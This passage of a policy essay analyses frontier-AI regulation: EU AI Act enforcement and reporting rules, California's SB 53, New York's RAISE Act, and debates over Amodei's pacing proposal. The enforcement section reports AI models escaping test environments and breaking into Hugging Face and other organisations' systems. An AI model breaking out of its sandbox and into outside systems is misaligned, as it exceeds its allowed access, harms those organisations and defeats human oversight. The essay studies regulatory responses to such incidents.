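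It requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify the size. In the earlier invented example, where the threshold is 60, a company using a 25-point margin would need safeguards once a model scored 35, while a company using a 5-point margin wouldn't need them until 55. If both tested a model that scored 40, only the first would decide it needed safeguards, but both could claim to comply.

A regulator could narrow this gap by asking for a company's record of past assessment errors. Suppose that its last ten assessments were all too low, the worst by 18 points. If the next error follows the same pattern, there is a 1 in 11 chance that it will be larger than any before. A margin of 18 points would be enough about 91% of the time, regardless of anyone's views on reasoning. Reaching 95% would take 19 past assessments, more than most developers have on comparable models. If progress is speeding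 up, past errors are a poor guide to new ones, which is a reason to require a larger margin.

Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have found its risks acceptable. That is close to a rule-out trigger, because a company that can't reach a conclusion may not proceed. If it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before they do, by restricting the model or withdrawing it if necessary. But the company is still the first to judge its own evidence.

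**Updates.** The company sends the EU's AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, a report that justifies the release and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". This list is the legal counterpart of the list of assumptions for the biology assistant. The company must revise the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gets new tools or more computing time, if a similar model causes a serious incident or nearly does, or if better tests show that the old ones were misleading. If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before giving users the new version. If none of these events occurs, its most capable models still need a new report every six months, unless they haven't changed or will be replaced in less than a month.

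These rules work on either view. If models reason, giving them more computing time is an obvious reason to reassess them, and if they fail on unfamiliar requests, so is putting them to new uses.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. By contrast, Anthropic had a veto over METR's review of its February risk report.

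The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must report if it reasonably suspects that the model was the cause, without waiting for proof.

Kolt and colleagues object to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects and so largely leaves out surprises. The code partly makes up for this by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, but it can't require a company to write a tier for a danger that nobody has imagined.

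### The first test of enforcement

The Commission's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order safeguards, impose a fine or have a model withdrawn. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Commission says its first choice is technical talks with companies, and it keeps the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

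The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also set up a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel.

Its first big dispute concerns models that escaped from tests. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in the summer, and Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its own models had got into three organisations' systems during testing. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies and may decide in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing their answers, according to the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It has found no breach and imposed no fine. The maximum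 fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

Both sides of the capability dispute could accept the questions the regulator sent. 黃 reports that in the second round it asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. People can establish that a break-in happened without agreeing on how the model did it, and an assessment that failed to foresee the break-in needs correcting whether the model reasoned its way in or repeated a known method.

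The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says it clearly doesn't apply to them. An unnamed Commission official replies that the Act does apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as it did here because Hugging Face has European customers. If Scannell is right, the binding rules start at release, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier. The code also covers development, but companies joined it voluntarily.

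### California and New York

The two main American laws on frontier models require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
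|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same |
| Main duty | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

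Neither law defines a dangerous level of ability. In California, a company's framework has to explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them and chooses safeguards. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow its framework. Because the company picks the thresholds, legislators with opposite views of AI could vote for the same text. A company that doubts AI is dangerous can write a short framework with thresholds far above its models' current abilities, which would do little harm if the company is right.

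Even if the sceptic is wrong, a weak framework is still lawful. A California developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A rule like this wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, but it would have made the withdrawal public.

New York considered a rule that relied much more on judgements about capability. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this provision and brought the law close to California's. The provision would have let the state stop a release, but a court would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable using the kind of evidence that Anthropic and METR couldn't interpret with confidence.

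A small penalty gives a company little reason to keep following a rule. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A commercially important launch could easily be worth more than $1 million, so California's law depends largely on publicity and on companies' wish to be seen obeying it.

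Federal law could still override both statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. A 2025 attempt to block state rules without replacing them with federal ones failed. At the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, and people were still arguing about whether one should override the states' rules.

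### How much evidence should a rule need?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton when they wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are the best-known advocates of resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. They also think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They recommend measures that help across many futures, such as stronger cyber defences, more technical expertise in government, and protection for whistleblowers.

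They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may build or own powerful models. Such limits are hard to enforce, and they concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failure would then affect everyone. A society that relied on keeping a model secret would be vulnerable if the model leaked.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy should rest on evidence, but argue that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation will delay action on real dangers. For decades, tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to release. Casper and his colleagues therefore propose rules designed to produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document risk assessments,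 report incidents and give outside auditors access.

The two lists overlap a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements and incident reporting, partly because these would reduce the uncertainty. Casper and his co-authors can justify most of their proposals without assuming that any model is dangerous. Amodei, who is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, has made a similar concession to sceptics, writing that an honest search for evidence of danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger" (quoted in Lawfare).

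They disagree about restrictive measures and about how long society has to respond. If AI spreads slowly, a government can watch for early harm, fix the weak points and tighten the rules later, but it may not have time to do this if abilities jump. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, noted in 2024 that a law could take another 24 months to pass after a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold. At that pace, a legislature that started drafting a cyber law when the 2024 safety case template came out would have finished at about the time the template's inability argument stopped holding for the best models.

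During the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, Transformer recommended a compromise in which the state makes companies write if-then commitments and keep them, but doesn't dictate what they contain. SB 53 later took roughly this form. Transformer argued that if dangerous abilities never appear, the tripwires are never triggered and development carries on. This was too hopeful about the tests, as the long doubt over models' abilities in biology has shown.

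Resilience measures avoid that difficulty because they don't require anyone to test a model. A DNA supplier that checks orders for dangerous sequences makes a weapon harder to build for a novice with a chatbot and for a trained biologist without one. A hospital that keeps offline backups recovers faster from an attack, whoever the attacker is. These measures are worth having whether the pattern-matching view or the reasoning view is right. But if the reasoning view is right, a defence built against known sequences may miss a new one, and a hospital can't replace its old equipment every time models improve.

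By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought preparation was enough. He wrote that advocates had concentrated on transparency laws and similar steps that keep options open, because AI's most radical effects hadn't yet appeared and little else was politically possible.

### One company's proposal

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

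- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to complete one whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with "roughly employee-like access" would check a company's safety practices.
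- **A speed limit.** For a set period, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first two of these would close the gap that the EU's research exemption may leave. The federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and obeying it wouldn't shield a company from lawsuits over harm it had carelessly caused. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Earlier that year, Anthropic had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for "surgical" preemption of state laws, limited to the safety matters that a federal law covers. According to The Decoder, that plan also included a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company couldn't choose the most lenient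 one.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because a slowdown can protect a leader's position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, observed that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, since one careless company is enough to endanger the public.

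The most specific proposal is the waiting period, which Amodei would initially set at 60 to 90 days. Its effect depends on how often better models arrive. The table shows the share of time a company's researchers would have to work without its newest model.

| Time between new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4% | 16% | 25% |
| Six months | 8% | 33% | 49% |
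| Three months | 15% | 66% | 99% |

The rule's effect therefore depends on the disputed facts. If progress is slow, it burdens a company little. If models start to improve very quickly, it holds back research most of the time, and no official has to declare that anything dangerous is happening. But it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could release many small improvements, none significant by itself, and a regulator would again have to argue about test scores.

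Lifland (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project. Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. The project's model estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait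 to slowing to 85.

Lifland accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but given the state of the science, he expects such decisions to depend on contested judgements. He would put more weight than Amodei does on capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips without knowing what a model can do, so a cap avoids the measurement problem almost entirely.

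It shifts the dispute to how tight the cap should be. If the reasoning view and the project's short timelines are right, a tight cap gains time that nothing else on the list would. If models mostly match patterns, the same cap holds back useful research for years to prevent an acceleration that would not have happened anyway. Sceptics who would accept a reporting duty have little reason to accept a cap unless it starts loose and tightens only in response to a measured signal. That signal would probably be the pace of progress, which METR could estimate only roughly even from inside Anthropic.

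Lifland also argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an international agreement because America's lead over China is far shorter than that. Amodei relies more on export controls and better protection of model weights to keep that lead while American companies slow down.

Any of these plans needs a majority in Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate on safety. Proposals that sceptics can also support, such as incident reports and outside testing, have the best chance of attracting Republican support.
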